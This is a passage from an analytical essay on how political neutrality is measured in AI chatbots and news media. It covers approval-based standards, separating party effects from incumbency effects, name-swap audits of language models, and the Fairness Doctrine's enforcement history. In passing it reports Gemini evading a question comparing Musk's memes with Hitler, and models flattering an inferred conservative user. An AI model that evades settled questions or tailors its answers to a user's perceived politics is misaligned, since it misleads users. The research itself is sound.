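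Unequal distrust of AI is harder to deal with. Suppose an answer argues both cases equally well, but 60% of one side approves and only 45% of the other, because the second group distrusts AI. To close the gap, a developer would have to tilt the answer towards the distrustful side, so the standard rewards a group for being hard to please. Stray and colleagues recognised that distrust could differ between the sides, but found an average gap of only 0.01 for the balanced answers. That is reassuring for now, but their participants had no reason to think that a low rating would change how a chatbot talks about politics. If campaigners knew that low ratings had this effect, they might encourage supporters to complain.

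### Popular falsehoods

People can approve of an answer that is wrong. If half the public believes a false claim, an answer that corrects it might get 90% approval from people who know the truth and 10% from believers, while an answer that calls the claim "disputed" might get 50% and 45%. Both answers are on the frontier, but maximum equal approval favors the evasive one.

Stray and colleagues answer that most real controversies involve values as well as facts, and that people object to misleading arguments from their opponents. An answer containing a falsehood should therefore lose approval on the side that recognizes it. This may well discourage outright lies, but it doesn't help much against vagueness, which gives neither side anything specific to object to. The researchers acknowledge that the effect on accuracy is still an open question. In *Politically Neutral AI*, Stray (2025) planned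 to test both factual and value questions, but the finished study covered only values.

Hall thinks some facts and principles matter more than perceived neutrality. He gives an example from February 2024, when a user asked Gemini whether Elon Musk tweeting memes or Hitler had done more harm to society. Gemini replied that it was up to each individual to decide.

The sensible solution, as with equal treatment, is to apply the standard only to contested questions, but the survey can't show which questions are contested.

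### Small groups and the choice of sides

Maximum equal approval gives a side with 10% of the public as much weight as one with 90%. Stray and colleagues use this to answer the criticism that equal treatment preserves existing inequalities of power. They argue that less powerful groups are often minorities, so equal weight usually helps them. They add that openly favouring the weaker side would drive the other side to another source of information, and that people often disagree about which side is weaker. They accept that unequal weights might sometimes be right.

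All of this helps only groups that count as a side. Stray and colleagues suggest choosing the sides with a method from the theory of fair representation. If an answer has room for k positions, any group with similar views that makes up at least 1/k of the population is entitled to representation. With four positions the threshold is 25%, and a group of 10% is guaranteed a place only if the answer has room for at least ten. Because the method goes by how many people hold a view, it can still leave out a strong argument with few supporters.

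PARETO used two sides per issue. On gun control, the researchers found three common survey questions and based theirs on one that sets the right to own guns against controlling gun ownership. Participants had to choose between stricter gun control and broad Second Amendment rights, although some people want both background checks and broad rights. Poole-Dayan and colleagues used the same question and found six viewpoints. An answer that pleases both of PARETO's sides could still leave several groups feeling ignored.

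### When leaders give cues

No officeholder decides what counts as neutral under maximum equal approval. A change of majority in Congress doesn't directly affect the score, and even a landslide gives the winning side no extra weight. In this respect, the score depends much less on who holds power than one based on the average legislator does.

Politicians can still influence it indirectly. If a president takes up an issue and moderate supporters change their minds or stop taking a side, approval on that side changes as it did for answer B. A president can also attack the technology. *Perceived political bias in LLMs reduces persuasive abilities* found in an experiment that a model persuades people less when they have been led to see it as politically biased. The experiment measured persuasion rather than approval, but supporters of a president who campaigns against "woke AI" might give AI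 answers lower ratings too. Hiding the model's name, as PARETO did, protects against attacks on a particular company but not against distrust of AI in general.

The choice of issues also reflects who was in power. Stray and colleagues chose issues partly from surveys about the country's most important problems. The polls they list on student debt date from 2021 and 2023, when President Biden was trying to cancel it, and those on birthright citizenship date from 2025, when President Trump was trying to end it.

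PARETO published all 1,600 answers, so anyone could measure these influences by showing the same answers to new participants after an election. Because the text would be the same, any real change in approval would have to come from the readers. Surveying the same people twice would be better. In the example with answer B, a repeat survey would show that 20 people had left side 2 and that nobody had changed their rating. The developer would then know that the extra 10 points of apparent slant came from a change in who was on each side.

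## Comparing treatment of the same event under different governments

A newspaper or language model may be harder on one politician than on another because of their parties, or because one is in power. Researchers can separate these two reasons by comparing how it treats the same event when different parties hold office.

### Party and office

Suppose a tester asks a model about the same misconduct by politicians of both parties, in and out of office, and scores the replies from 0 (not critical) to 100 (extremely critical). The numbers are invented.

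| | In office | Out of office |
|---|---|---|
| Democrat | 60 | 50 |
| Republican | 70 | 60 |

The model's responses are 10 points more critical of Republicans than of Democrats in the same position (the party difference). They are also 10 points more critical of politicians of either party who are in office than of those out of office (the incumbency effect).

A test that asks only about the real government and the real opposition covers half of this table. Under a Republican president it compares 70 with 50 and finds a gap of 20 points. Under a Democrat it compares 60 with 60 and finds none, so a frozen model would seem to lose its bias on inauguration day. If the gap is the score for Republicans minus the score for Democrats, then

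gap under a Republican president = party difference + incumbency effect

gap under a Democratic president = party difference − incumbency effect

With a result from each kind of year, a tester can calculate both the party difference and the incumbency effect. The party difference is half the sum of the two gaps, (20 + 0) ÷ 2 = 10, and the incumbency effect is half the difference between the two gaps, (20 − 0) ÷ 2 = 10.

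A developer who had only the first result might train the model to be 20 points gentler on Republicans. Republicans' scores would drop to 50 in office and 40 out of office, and the gap under a Republican president would disappear. But once a Democrat took over, the Democrat in office would score 60 and the Republican in opposition would score 40, a gap of 20 points the other way.

### Economic news under Clinton and Bush

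One way to remove the incumbency effect is to compare only politicians who are in office. Larcinese, Puglisi and Snyder (2010), in *Partisan Bias in Economic News*, did this with newspaper stories from 1996 to 2005, about half of them from Bill Clinton's presidency and half from George W. Bush's. They counted stories on unemployment, inflation, the budget deficit and the trade deficit, and checked whether bad figures got more attention under one president than under the other. For each newspaper they fitted an equation that, for unemployment, amounts to

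share of stories on unemployment = a + b × U + g × D + d × (U × D) + other terms

U is the unemployment rate, and D is 1 under a Democratic president and 0 under a Republican. When unemployment rises by one point, the share of stories about it rises by b under a Republican and by b + d under a Democrat. A positive d therefore means the newspaper reacts more strongly to bad news under Democrats.

The Fresno Bee was at one extreme, with a d of −0.87. For each extra point of unemployment, it devoted 0.87 percentage points less of its coverage to the subject under Clinton than under Bush, a large difference given that only 1.35% of its stories were about unemployment. The Bismarck Tribune was at the other extreme, with a d of 0.46. Most of the largest newspapers were much closer to zero, including the New York Times at −0.075.

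These figures don't show which newspapers were biased, because other news may have left less room for economic news under one president than under the other. Larcinese and colleagues thought two presidents were too few to rule this out, so they compared newspapers with one another, since a war or a terrorist attack takes up space in all of them. They sorted 101 newspapers by how often each endorsed Democratic or Republican candidates. When unemployment was one percentage point above average, the most pro-Republican group published about 10% fewer stories on it under Bush than under Clinton, and the most pro-Democratic group published about 7% more.

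The results for the other issues were weaker or followed a different pattern. Coverage of the budget deficit depended on the politics of a newspaper's readers, not on its endorsements. When the deficit grew, newspapers in strongly Republican areas ran about 20% more stories on it under Bush than under Clinton, and those in strongly Democratic areas ran about 28% more. Because both groups covered the deficit more under Bush, the study can show only that the difference was larger in Democratic areas. Inflation coverage had no partisan pattern.

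Before 1965, the Los Angeles Times gave more coverage to high unemployment and inflation under Democratic presidents than under Republican ones. Otis Chandler, who became publisher in 1960, wanted to end the newspaper's reputation for favouring Republicans, and after 1965 the difference disappeared. This is only one newspaper, but the timing suggests that the people who run a newspaper can change how it treats each party.

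Puglisi and Snyder (2011), in *Newspaper Coverage of Political Scandals*, found a similar pattern in about 200 newspapers' coverage of 32 scandals. Newspapers that tended to endorse Democrats gave relatively more space to Republican scandals, and those that tended to endorse Republicans did the opposite, even after controlling for readers' politics. Every newspaper had the same 32 scandals to choose from, so if the Republican ones were more serious, coverage of them would have been higher in all the newspapers, not just those that endorsed Democrats.

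### Newspapers and judges on the same cases

In *Measuring Explicit Political Positions of Media*, Ho and Quinn (2008) got a closer match by studying editorials about Supreme Court cases, where newspapers and justices give their views on the same question. They collected more than 1,500 editorials by 25 newspapers on 495 cases from 1994 to 2004 and treated each editorial as a vote. A statistical model then placed newspapers and justices on one scale, with those who usually took the same side close together. Eighteen of the 25 newspapers were probably to the left of the median justice, but according to the summary on Good Authority, this may be because the sample consisted of large, elite, urban newspapers.

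The reference point here, the median justice, doesn't move at every election, and the same nine justices sat for nearly the whole period. But presidents choose the justices, and a single appointment can move the median.

Puglisi and Snyder (2015), in *Balanced US Press*, found that the news and editorial sections of American newspapers have almost identical political positions on average. This suggests that editorials, though meant to contain opinions, can indicate the politics of the news pages. The Wall Street Journal may be an exception, since Groseclose and Milyo placed its news pages far to the left of its conservative editorials.

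### The BBC in 2007 and 2012

The BBC has a duty to be impartial. *BBC Breadth of Opinion Review*, by Wahl-Jorgensen, Sambrook and colleagues at Cardiff University, compared the broadcaster's coverage from 15 October to 15 November 2007, when Labour's Gordon Brown was prime minister, with its coverage on the same dates in 2012, when the Conservative David Cameron led a coalition with the Liberal Democrats. The researchers coded 500 stories about immigration, religion and the European Union (EU). The table gives each party's share of the sources whose party they could identify.

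| | In office | Out of office |
|---|---|---|
| Labour | 45.0% (2007) | 26.3% (2012) |
| Conservative | 48.4% (2012) | 41.0% (2007) |

The governing party led in both years, by 4.0 points under Labour in 2007 and by 22.1 under the Conservatives in 2012. The formulas for the two gaps imply that holding office added about 13 points to a party's lead and being Conservative added about 9. Individual politicians followed the same pattern. In 2007 Brown appeared as a source 46 times and Cameron, then leader of the opposition, 27 times. In 2012 Cameron appeared 53 times and Labour's Ed Miliband 15.

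Berry (2013), in *Hard Evidence*, concluded from these data that the BBC gives more space to Conservatives and does not lean left. The figures do count against the claim that it favoured Labour, but the nine points have other possible explanations. Wahl-Jorgensen and colleagues point out that the governments were at different stages. In 2007 Labour had been in power for ten years and the opposition was gaining ground, whereas in 2012 the Conservatives had governed for two years and Labour was still regrouping. The EU also made up half of the stories in 2012, compared with a third in 2007. Most of the 2012 broadcast coverage of the EU concerned a budget dispute in which Cameron faced rebels in his own party, so he and the rebels both counted as Conservative sources.

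A count of sources also leaves out what they say and how journalists treat them. A minister answering accusations counts the same as one announcing a popular policy.

Labour's share was 18.7 points higher in government than in opposition, while the Conservatives' was 7.4 points higher. With one period per government, nobody can tell whether office is worth more to one party or whether both parties lost space to others in the second period. Their combined share fell from 86.0% in 2007 to 74.7% in 2012, partly because the Scottish National Party rose from nothing to 8.5%. That fall of 11.3 points is exactly the difference between 18.7 and 7.4.

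Data from more periods would help, provided the programmes are comparable. A later Cardiff study, reported in The Media Leader's *Broadcast debate shows prioritising Labour and Tory guests despite third-party surge*, looked at five debate programmes after Labour had returned to power. Labour got 39% of the airtime and the Conservatives 38.1%, so a Labour government again had only a small lead. But producers choose debate guests partly for balance, so the gap would probably be smaller there than in the news. Whether Labour got its fair share also depends on the reference point, because it had 63.2% of members of parliament but had won only 33.7% of the vote.

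### Swapping names in a prompt

A tester can show a language model the same event repeatedly and change only the politician's name, which nobody can do with a newspaper. Yeste, Greco and colleagues (2026) did this in *Sánchez, Feijóo, or Abascal?* with 1,075 posts on X by three Spanish party leaders: the centre-left prime minister Pedro Sánchez, the centre-right opposition leader Alberto Núñez Feijóo and the radical-right leader Santiago Abascal. They removed the names of the leaders and their parties from the posts, then had a small open model, gpt-oss-20b, play 791 invented characters and react to each post four times, once with no author named and once under each leader's name. They scored support as 1, a neutral reaction as 0 and rejection as −1.

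Adding any of the three leaders' names to the same text lowered support for it, by an average of 0.100 for Sánchez, 0.100 for Feijóo and 0.191 for Abascal. Characters who had placed themselves on the left penalised Sánchez least, and those on the right penalised Feijóo least. On posts about corruption, however, characters of all leanings penalised all three names. Keeping the text constant was important because the leaders' own posts got very different reactions even without a name, averaging 0.47 for Sánchez's, 0.28 for Feijóo's and −0.35 for Abascal's.

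The equal results for Sánchez and Feijóo do not prove that the model treats the two parties equally. Sánchez was the only one of the three in office, so a lean against the right could have cancelled out an incumbency effect, as in the invented example under a Democratic president. Feijóo and Abascal were both in opposition, so incumbency can't explain the difference between their results. The experiment measures how the model portrays voters, which may differ from how it writes about these politicians when it isn't playing a character.

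*A Scalable Entity-Based Framework for Auditing Bias in LLMs* (Elbouanani, Tuo and Popescu, 2026) swapped the names of 984 politicians from many countries into sentences that 16 open models had to classify, for example by whether each described misconduct. Every sentence contained enough evidence to settle the answer, so the name should make no difference. Hiding business ties, for instance, is a conflict of interest whoever does it.

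On a scale where 0 is the average politician and 1 is one standard deviation above that, politicians of the left and centre averaged 0.040 and those of the right and far right averaged −0.052. Individual politicians varied far more. Joe Biden scored 0.37 and Donald Trump −0.87, a gap of 1.24, more than 13 times the gap between the two sides' averages. A test that swaps only the best-known leader of each party therefore mostly measures what the model has learned about those two people.

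Elbouanani and colleagues grouped politicians by political alignment and gender, not by whether they held office. Chen and colleagues' party swap, in which models voted on parliamentary motions, included governing parties, so it offers some evidence on whether holding office matters. Most models became less supportive of Dutch motions when the prompt attributed them to the VVD, which was in government throughout the period. They reacted similarly to the PVV and Forum for Democracy, which spent most or all of that period in opposition. Where attribution increased support, the increase tended to be larger for left and centre-left parties, including D66, which was in government for most of the period, and the Socialist Party, which was not. Models' reactions therefore matched a party's left-right position more closely than whether it was in government.

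### Testing all four combinations

To separate party from office, a tester needs all four combinations in the table. The test could use acts that a politician can commit in or out of power, such as hiding a gift from a donor, and attribute each act to a Democrat in office, a Democrat in opposition, a Republican in office and a Republican in opposition. The tester should state in the prompt who is in office, because a frozen model may otherwise rely on who governed when its training data ended. Everything else should stay the same, including any information about the user. *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor* (2026) found that models' survey answers moved sharply towards Republican ones when a prompt introduced the user as a conservative Republican.

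Invented names keep the model's knowledge of real politicians out of the test. The tester should first check that the model doesn't recognise them. Yeste and colleagues did this by asking their model 20 times about each leader and about three made-up controls. The model named the right party for every leader and never recognised a control. But even invented names can affect the answers. Elbouanani, Dufraisse and Popescu (2025), in *Analyzing Political Bias in LLMs via Target-Oriented Sentiment Classification*, put 1,319 politicians' names into 450 news sentences and asked models whether each sentence was positive, neutral or negative about the person. The answers varied with the name, and fictional names of the same gender, age and country reduced this variation but did not remove it. A tester should therefore use each invented name equally often for both parties.

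The party label also carries associations that can become outdated. In Spain's monthly opinion surveys, right-wing respondents ranked the three leaders in the same order as the right-wing characters in Yeste and colleagues' study every month until the end of 2024, but in only 4 of the 20 surveys after that. The model's knowledge ended in June 2024. A test could avoid party labels by describing two parties in an invented country, but a model that is fair to invented parties may not be fair to the real ones people ask chatbots about.

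Real cases are a useful check on the invented ones. The tester could look for similar acts by past governments of both parties in one country, or by left-wing and right-wing governments in power at the same time in different countries. If a model is harsher on left-wing incumbents in one country and on right-wing incumbents in another, holding office explains the harshness better than party does. Removing the names may not hide who was involved, because a model can recognise a famous scandal from its details.

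Swapping names in real cases can also produce implausible pairings, such as a post that speaks for the government attributed to the leader of the opposition. Using a keyword search, Yeste and colleagues found that 46% of the posts in their study were implausible under at least one of the three names. Names lowered support by 0.07 to 0.09 when they belonged to the true author, but by 0.15 to 0.23 when the match was implausible. Part of the apparent bias may be a reaction to the mismatch. The two groups contained different posts, so this comparison is only suggestive.

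If an AI grader scores the replies, researchers should first replace the names and party labels with neutral placeholders, because the models that judged sentences differently depending on the name were doing much the same job as a grader.

The test needs a fair number of acts. If scores for single replies vary independently with a standard deviation of 20 points, and each of 100 acts appears in all four versions, the party difference has a standard error of about 20 ÷ √100 = 2 points. A difference of 10 points would then be clear, but one of 2 points could easily be chance.

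### Whether models should be harder on incumbents

A model that is more critical of incumbents may be doing what a good journalist does. People in office can do more harm than people in opposition. A threat to prosecute critics, for example, is more serious from a president than from a defeated candidate. A developer therefore has a good reason to aim for a party difference of zero but no similar reason to remove the incumbency effect.

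The incumbency effect should still be the same for both parties. Suppose a model's criticism score is 55 for both parties out of office, but 60 for Democrats and 75 for Republicans in office. Taking office then raises criticism by 5 points for a Democrat and by 20 for a Republican. The average party difference is only 7.5 points because it combines a 15-point gap in office with no gap in opposition.

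Even an equal incumbency effect has a drawback if one party stays in power for years. Its supporters would see the model criticise their side more than the other throughout that time, and they could not tell from their own conversations whether this was because of the party itself or because it was in office. A developer could show them the reason by publishing all four scores.

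## How the Fairness Doctrine judged balance

From 1949 to 1987, the Fairness Doctrine required American radio and television stations to cover public controversies in a balanced way. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which licensed the stations, had to decide whether they complied, while the presidency changed parties five times. Like today's testers of language models, FCC officials had to work out which questions called for balance and how to recognise it.

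### The two duties

In 1941 the FCC had appeared to forbid stations to broadcast their own editorials. A report in 1949 reversed this and set out what became the Fairness Doctrine. The Congressional Research Service's *Fairness Doctrine*, a briefing for members of Congress, describes two duties:

- A station had to give a reasonable share of its airtime to controversial issues of public importance.
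- It had to provide a reasonable opportunity for contrasting views on those issues.

A station had to work out what the opposing views were and who could present them best, without waiting for critics to ask for airtime. It had to give the time free if no sponsor would pay. The balance could come from other programmes, so a one-sided documentary was legal if the station aired the other side elsewhere.

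The justification for the doctrine was that frequencies are scarce. Two stations on one frequency drown each other out, so only some of the people who want to broadcast can, and Congress had told the FCC to license them in the public interest. The Supreme Court accepted this reasoning in *Red Lion Broadcasting Co. v. FCC* (1969). A Pennsylvania radio station had broadcast an attack by the preacher Billy James Hargis on the author Fred Cook, and had refused Cook time to reply. The Court held that the rights of viewers and listeners came before those of broadcasters, but added that it might reconsider if the doctrine reduced coverage of public issues. In a 1974 report the FCC found no credible evidence that this was happening and kept the doctrine. It later changed its mind and abandoned the doctrine in 1987.

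People often confuse the doctrine with two narrower rules. The equal-time rule, which is still in force, requires a station that gives airtime to a candidate for public office to offer the same to rivals for that office, with exceptions such as newscasts. The personal attack rule, at issue in *Red Lion*, applied when a broadcast on a public issue attacked someone's character. The station had a week to notify that person, send a script or tape and offer time for a reply. Unlike these rules, the general doctrine gave nobody a right to appear, because the station chose the speakers.

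### What a complainant had to prove

The FCC did not monitor broadcasts for fairness, so a case began only when somebody complained. The federal appeals court for the D.C. Circuit set out the procedure in *American Security Council Education Foundation v. Federal Communications Commission* (1979). A viewer had to complain to the station first. If the reply was unsatisfactory, the viewer could write to the FCC with evidence specific enough to show a violation unless the station rebutted it. The complaint had to identify the station, the issue, and the date and time of the programme. It also had to give grounds for believing the station had presented only one side, and say whether the station had offered or planned to air the other.

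The hardest part of a complaint was showing that the station's programmes as a whole lacked the other side. The FCC eventually accepted statements from people who routinely watched the evening news and a good part of a station's public affairs programmes, but it would not help complainants gather evidence. *Broadcast Fairness* (Rowan, 1984) describes a 1973 complaint by the Wilderness Society about commercials on ABC that favoured one way of cutting timber. The FCC ruled that ABC did not have to disclose what it had broadcast, and dismissed the complaint because the society could not prove that ABC had never aired the opposing case.

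If a complaint got past this stage, the FCC asked the station to respond. It then judged whether the station had acted reasonably and in good faith in identifying the issue and in choosing the views, the speakers and the amount of time. The FCC did not decide for itself what balanced coverage would have been, so two stations could treat the same controversy quite differently and both pass.

The FCC was deliberately lenient. It feared that strict policing would intrude on free speech and lead stations to avoid controversy, which would defeat the first duty. For the same reasons, it asked for a reasonable opportunity rather than equal time. An equal division requires someone to decide how many sides there are, and the doctrine covered only "major" or "significant" viewpoints. Stations had some freedom to decide which ones qualified.

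### Defining the issue

The FCC admitted in its 1974 report that identifying the issue a programme had raised was among its most difficult problems. A dispute over an NBC documentary, *Pensions: The Broken Promise*, shows how much could depend on how the issue was identified.

The award-winning NBC documentary, broadcast in 1972, was about abuses in private pension schemes. Accuracy in Media, a conservative watchdog group, complained that it was one-sided. In 1973 the FCC defined the issue as the "performance and need for regulation of private pension plans". By that definition, NBC had aired mainly one side of a live controversy and was obliged to present the other. NBC replied that its subject was the problems in some pension schemes. Hardly anyone denied that some schemes had failed their members, so by NBC's definition there was no controversy to balance.

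An appeals court sided with NBC in 1974 because it found the network's view of its own programme reasonable. The court later withdrew the decision because Congress had passed a law on pensions and the dispute no longer mattered. According to the FCC's *Fairness Report* (1985), the case lasted four years and cost NBC about $100,000 in legal fees.

A station could also argue that its subject was not a controversial issue of public importance. The FCC sided with stations that argued this about monopolies in the grain and beef industries and about the depiction of Jesus Christ. These decisions served the same purpose as sorting questions into contested and settled ones does today, except that the broadcaster made the initial judgment and the FCC intervened only if that judgment was unreasonable.

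### Counting the seconds

Once the issue was clear, the FCC's staff mostly measured time. James McKinney, who ran the division responsible, told a hearing in 1985 that staff went through recordings with stopwatches and added up the seconds for each side. They also had to judge what the words meant, for instance whether a commercial favoured nuclear power or something related to it.

Rowan follows one case, which began when a CBS programme ran a ten-minute report on motorcycle safety in September 1979. Abate, a motorcyclists' organisation, complained that the report was unfair to opponents of compulsory helmets. An engineer who had held the world motorcycle speed record until 1977 had argued for helmets, and Abate compared the speaker on its own side to a ventriloquist's dummy. The FCC ruled in April 1981, nineteen months after the broadcast. It had counted 30 seconds for helmets and 15 seconds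 against, and it could not say that CBS had been unreasonable.

The FCC declined to judge how good each side's case was because that would have meant second-guessing editors. It therefore counted fifteen seconds from a weak speaker the same as fifteen seconds from a strong one, which left Abate's actual complaint unanswered.

Balance can be measured by number of broadcasts as well as by total time. A 1971 case concerned commercials about the Alaska pipeline that Esso ran on NBC. The ratio between the two sides was 2 to 1 by total time but almost 5 to 1 by number of broadcasts. The FCC rejected the complaint, though the commissioners disagreed about how to do the calculation.

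Stations did not have to meet a fixed ratio. In 1980 the San Francisco radio station KKHI ran 135 advertisements for a ballot measure to repeal rent controls and apparently none against it. It offered opponents one free advertisement for every five paid ones. The FCC told the station its answer was inadequate, partly because it was unclear whether the offer covered the 135 advertisements that had already run. KKHI then gave the opponents 42 free advertisements, which brought the ratio for the last month of the campaign to about 1.4 to 1, and the FCC was satisfied.

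### Complaints and outcomes

The table gives the FCC's own counts of complaints, where they survive in these sources. A dash means that they give no figure.

| Period | Complaints | Stations asked to respond | Rulings against stations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fiscal year 1973 | about 2,400 | 94 | – |
| Fiscal years 1973–76 | 49,801 | about 4 per 1,000 | about 1 per 1,000 |
| Fiscal year 1980 | 10,301 | 28 | 6 |
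| 1981 | 5,932 | – | 3 |
| 1984 | 6,787 | – | – |

The D.C. Circuit took the figures in the first row from the FCC's 1974 report. The next three rows are from Rowan, who got the figures for 1973–76 from a study by Steven Simmons. The last row is from the FCC's 1985 report and includes general inquiries as well as complaints.

These totals understate a a well-documented complaint's chance of success, because most complaints were telephone calls. According to FCC documents, calls made up 80 to 90% of complaints, and a call could not lead to action against a station unless the caller followed it up with detailed evidence. In an election year the agency received only 1,000 to 2,000 letters. The six rulings against stations in 1980 therefore amount to 0.06% of all complaints but roughly 0.3 to 0.6% of the written ones. The total for 1973–76 is also inflated by 36,000 complaints about one programme,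 *Guns of Autumn*. If none of those led to a ruling, roughly 1 in 280 of the remaining complaints succeeded.

Even complaints sent by letter rarely advanced. The staff filed about half of the letters without a reply, many because they were only copies of letters to stations. They sent about half of the remaining complainants a five-page form explaining what a proper complaint required, and most of those people never wrote again. Between 1979 and 1981, the commissioners upheld their staff in all 18 fairness cases that complainants or stations appealed to them.

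Not every ruling against a station concerned balance. All three in 1981 were about failing to identify a sponsor properly. The FCC found only once that a station had breached the first duty, to cover important issues at all. That was in 1976, when a West Virginia radio station had neglected the local controversy over strip mining.

The FCC argued in 1985 that the success rate for complaints was low because most stations obeyed the rules. But the official in charge of enforcement had told Rowan's researchers, "Of course we make it tough." The procedure filtered out nearly all complaints before anyone looked at a programme, so the low success rate is very weak evidence of how balanced American broadcasting was.

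A station that lost a fairness case usually received a letter of admonishment for its file or had to explain how it would make up the missing coverage. The FCC never fined anyone for a general fairness violation, although it could impose fines under the personal attack rule. Its strongest sanction was refusing to renew a station's licence, which expired every few years. Two stations, WLBT and WXUR, lost their licences in disputes over fairness. WLBT, a television station in Jackson, Mississippi, promoted segregation and cut off network reports on civil rights. The FCC wanted to renew its licence, but an appeals court overruled the agency.

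### The WXUR licence

A religious group led by the conservative preacher Carl McIntire bought WXUR, a radio station in Media, Pennsylvania, after promising to follow the Fairness Doctrine. Its programmes were mostly political argument, some of it vicious. On one phone-in, a caller blamed Jewish people for obscene mail, and the host enthusiastically agreed.

When WXUR's licence came up for renewal, an FCC hearing examiner decided in the station's favour, finding it "almost inconceivable" that any station could have broadcast more varied opinions on so many issues. In 1970 the commissioners overruled the examiner and refused to renew the licence. They accepted that WXUR had aired opposing views, but objected that the people who held them had to speak in a hostile setting.

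Both judgments are defensible, because the examiner considered the range of opinion a listener could hear, while the commissioners considered how the hosts treated each side. The method the staff later used for motorcycle helmets would have counted an opponent's minutes in full, however rude the host was. The commissioners were probably right that abuse can make a minute of airtime worth less, but when officials consider tone, a station cannot easily predict whether it will pass.

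In 1972 an appeals court upheld the FCC's refusal to renew WXUR's license, relying on the owners' misrepresentation of their plans rather than on the Fairness Doctrine. Judge David Bazelon dissented, arguing that the public had lost both a point of view and much debate. WXUR is the only station whose renewal the FCC itself refused partly for unfairness, and it covered far more controversy than most stations.

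### A content analysis of CBS News

The most ambitious attempt to prove imbalance came from the American Security Council Education Foundation, a group that wanted a stronger national defence. It thought television news was too dovish and set out in 1972 to show this with statistics. It chose to study CBS, whose evening news had the largest audience, and hired Ernest Lefever of the Brookings Institution to coordinate the research.

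The researchers transcribed 1,396 items from the *CBS Evening News* of 1972. They first tried to find a viewpoint in every item, including battlefield reports from Vietnam, but different analysts reached different conclusions about those. They therefore kept only explicit opinions, whether from CBS journalists or from people in the news, and ignored pictures and tone of voice. This left 274 items containing 2,235 sentences, which they sorted into three groups:

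- Viewpoint A: the threat to the United States is greater than the government thinks, or the country should do more about it.
- Viewpoint B: the government's view of the threat is about right, or its efforts are adequate.
- Viewpoint C: the threat is smaller than the government thinks, or the country should do less.

On the defence budget, for example, A meant a substantial increase, B the present level and C a substantial cut. The reference point was the US government's actual position, which in 1972 was President Nixon's.

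| Viewpoint | Sentences | Share |
|---|---|---|
| A (do more) | 79 | 3.54% |
| B (government position) | 774 | 34.63% |
| C (do less) | 1,382 | 61.83% |

Viewers heard C about seventeen times as often as A. Counting words instead of sentences changed the shares by less than one percentage point. Most of the gap came from the 1,719 sentences about Vietnam, where C outnumbered A by 48 to 1. On the other subjects the ratio was a little over 3 to 1, and the study's figures imply that more than half of the sentences on those subjects supported the government. Among opinions from CBS's own journalists, which the researchers counted separately, C outnumbered A by 25 to 1.

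Some of the coding was questionable. Senator William Proxmire said that the defence budget proposed by Nixon's opponent, George McGovern, was too low, but denied that it amounted to surrender. The researchers counted this as C. They also admitted that they often had to "sense" an A position in a vague remark, such as newsreader Walter Cronkite's reminder that Chinese weapons had killed Americans.

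### Why the judges disagreed

The foundation filed its complaint in 1976, asking the FCC to make CBS give viewpoint A a reasonable hearing. The FCC dismissed the complaint without requiring CBS to answer it. A divided D.C. Circuit panel ordered the FCC to get a response from CBS, but the full court reheard the case and in 1979 ruled for the FCC, six to three.

Judge Edward Tamm, writing for the majority, held that "national security" was not a particular, well-defined issue. The study had combined arms control, relations with China, the Vietnam War and an amnesty for draft evaders. Tamm reasoned that an opinion on the amnesty neither supports nor contradicts an opinion on a missile treaty, so adding them together cannot show whether viewers heard both sides of either issue. A complaint could cover several topics only if an average viewer would see that a view on one was relevant to the others.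 Otherwise, CBS would have had to review at least a year of news without knowing which reports counted.

Chief Judge Skelly Wright agreed and also objected to the measure itself. He wrote that in a two-party system it is "absurd" to treat the sitting government's position as a norm from which opinions should depart equally in both directions. In 1972, Nixon was running for re-election against McGovern, who wanted to spend much less on defence. A network that gave the two candidates equal time would have broadcast plenty of B and C views and almost no A views, so the study would have found it biased. Wright suggested that similar coverage could have produced a different result if a Democrat had been president.

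Suppose a newscast contains 50 sentences in favour of Nixon's defence policy and 50 in favour of McGovern's, and the winner of the election puts his own policy into effect.

| Sentences | Code if Nixon is president | Code if McGovern is president |
|---|---|---|
| 50 for Nixon's policy | B | A |
| 50 for McGovern's policy | C | B |

The newscast looks dovish under Nixon, with 50 sentences of C and none of A, but the same recording looks hawkish under McGovern, with 50 of A and none of C. A measure with this reference point would also reverse its rating of a model that hadn't changed.

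Wright's argument explains why A was so rare, but not why C was so much more common than B. Equal time for the candidates would have made B and C roughly equal, but C led by 1,382 to 774. The researchers had anticipated the point about the election, and replied that CBS should have looked beyond the two campaigns because many politicians and military experts wanted a stronger defence. They conceded that more members of Congress were calling for cuts than for increases, but didn't think this justified a ratio of seventeen to one.

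Wright suggested comparing views with a measurable status quo instead, for instance by asking whether each speaker wanted to raise, lower or maintain the defence budget. That would make the coding clearer, but the reference point would still depend on who holds power, because the people in office set the budget. However, budgets usually change more slowly than presidents do.

Judge Malcolm Wilkey, writing for the three dissenters, found it "plain as day" that the issue was whether the country should do more, less or the same about threats to its security. He said that about thirty newspaper and magazine articles had discussed the study, and that their writers had all understood the question. The FCC had accepted complaints on subjects as broad as abortion and women's liberation. Wilkey asked why, if combining topics was the problem, the FCC had not looked at the study's separate results for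 Vietnam or the Soviet Union. He thought doubts about the coding should be considered after CBS had replied. The FCC's rules accepted a statement from a few regular viewers as grounds for an inquiry, and these complainants had gone through a whole year of broadcasts.

The dissenters seem to have the better argument on procedure. A network could lean slightly the same way on twenty subjects, and its coverage of each would pass a test of reasonableness. Anyone trying to detect the pattern would have to add the subjects together, which the majority made very difficult. But if the case had gone further, the foundation would still have had to defend its reference point, and Wright's objection to that reference point was strong.

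### France's speaking-time rule

French law gives the sitting government a special place in the calculation, an approach Wright considered absurd. Since 2018, outside election campaigns, radio and television stations have had to reserve a third of politicians' speaking time for the president, the president's staff and the ministers. The president's words count only when they belong to the national political debate. Stations divide the other two-thirds among the parties according to their importance, judged by factors such as election results, seats and opinion polls. The regulator, Arcom, checks the totals.

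This rule is much easier to enforce than the Fairness Doctrine was, because officials count time by the speaker's affiliation and don't have to define an issue or decide which side a sentence supports. It also gives a party more airtime when it is in government. Suppose a party is entitled to 30% of the time that the parties share. In opposition, it gets 30% of two-thirds, or 20% of the total. If it then wins the presidency and fills every ministry, it also gets the executive's third, for a total of about 53%, even if its entitlement as a party stays the same. A station that kept its old proportions after the election would break the rule.

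## Who used the Fairness Doctrine, and what it did to broadcasting

The FCC opened a fairness case only when somebody complained, so the doctrine was most useful to people with the staff to monitor stations and write to them. Both major American parties had such staff, and each used the doctrine against critics when it held the White House.

### The campaign against right-wing radio

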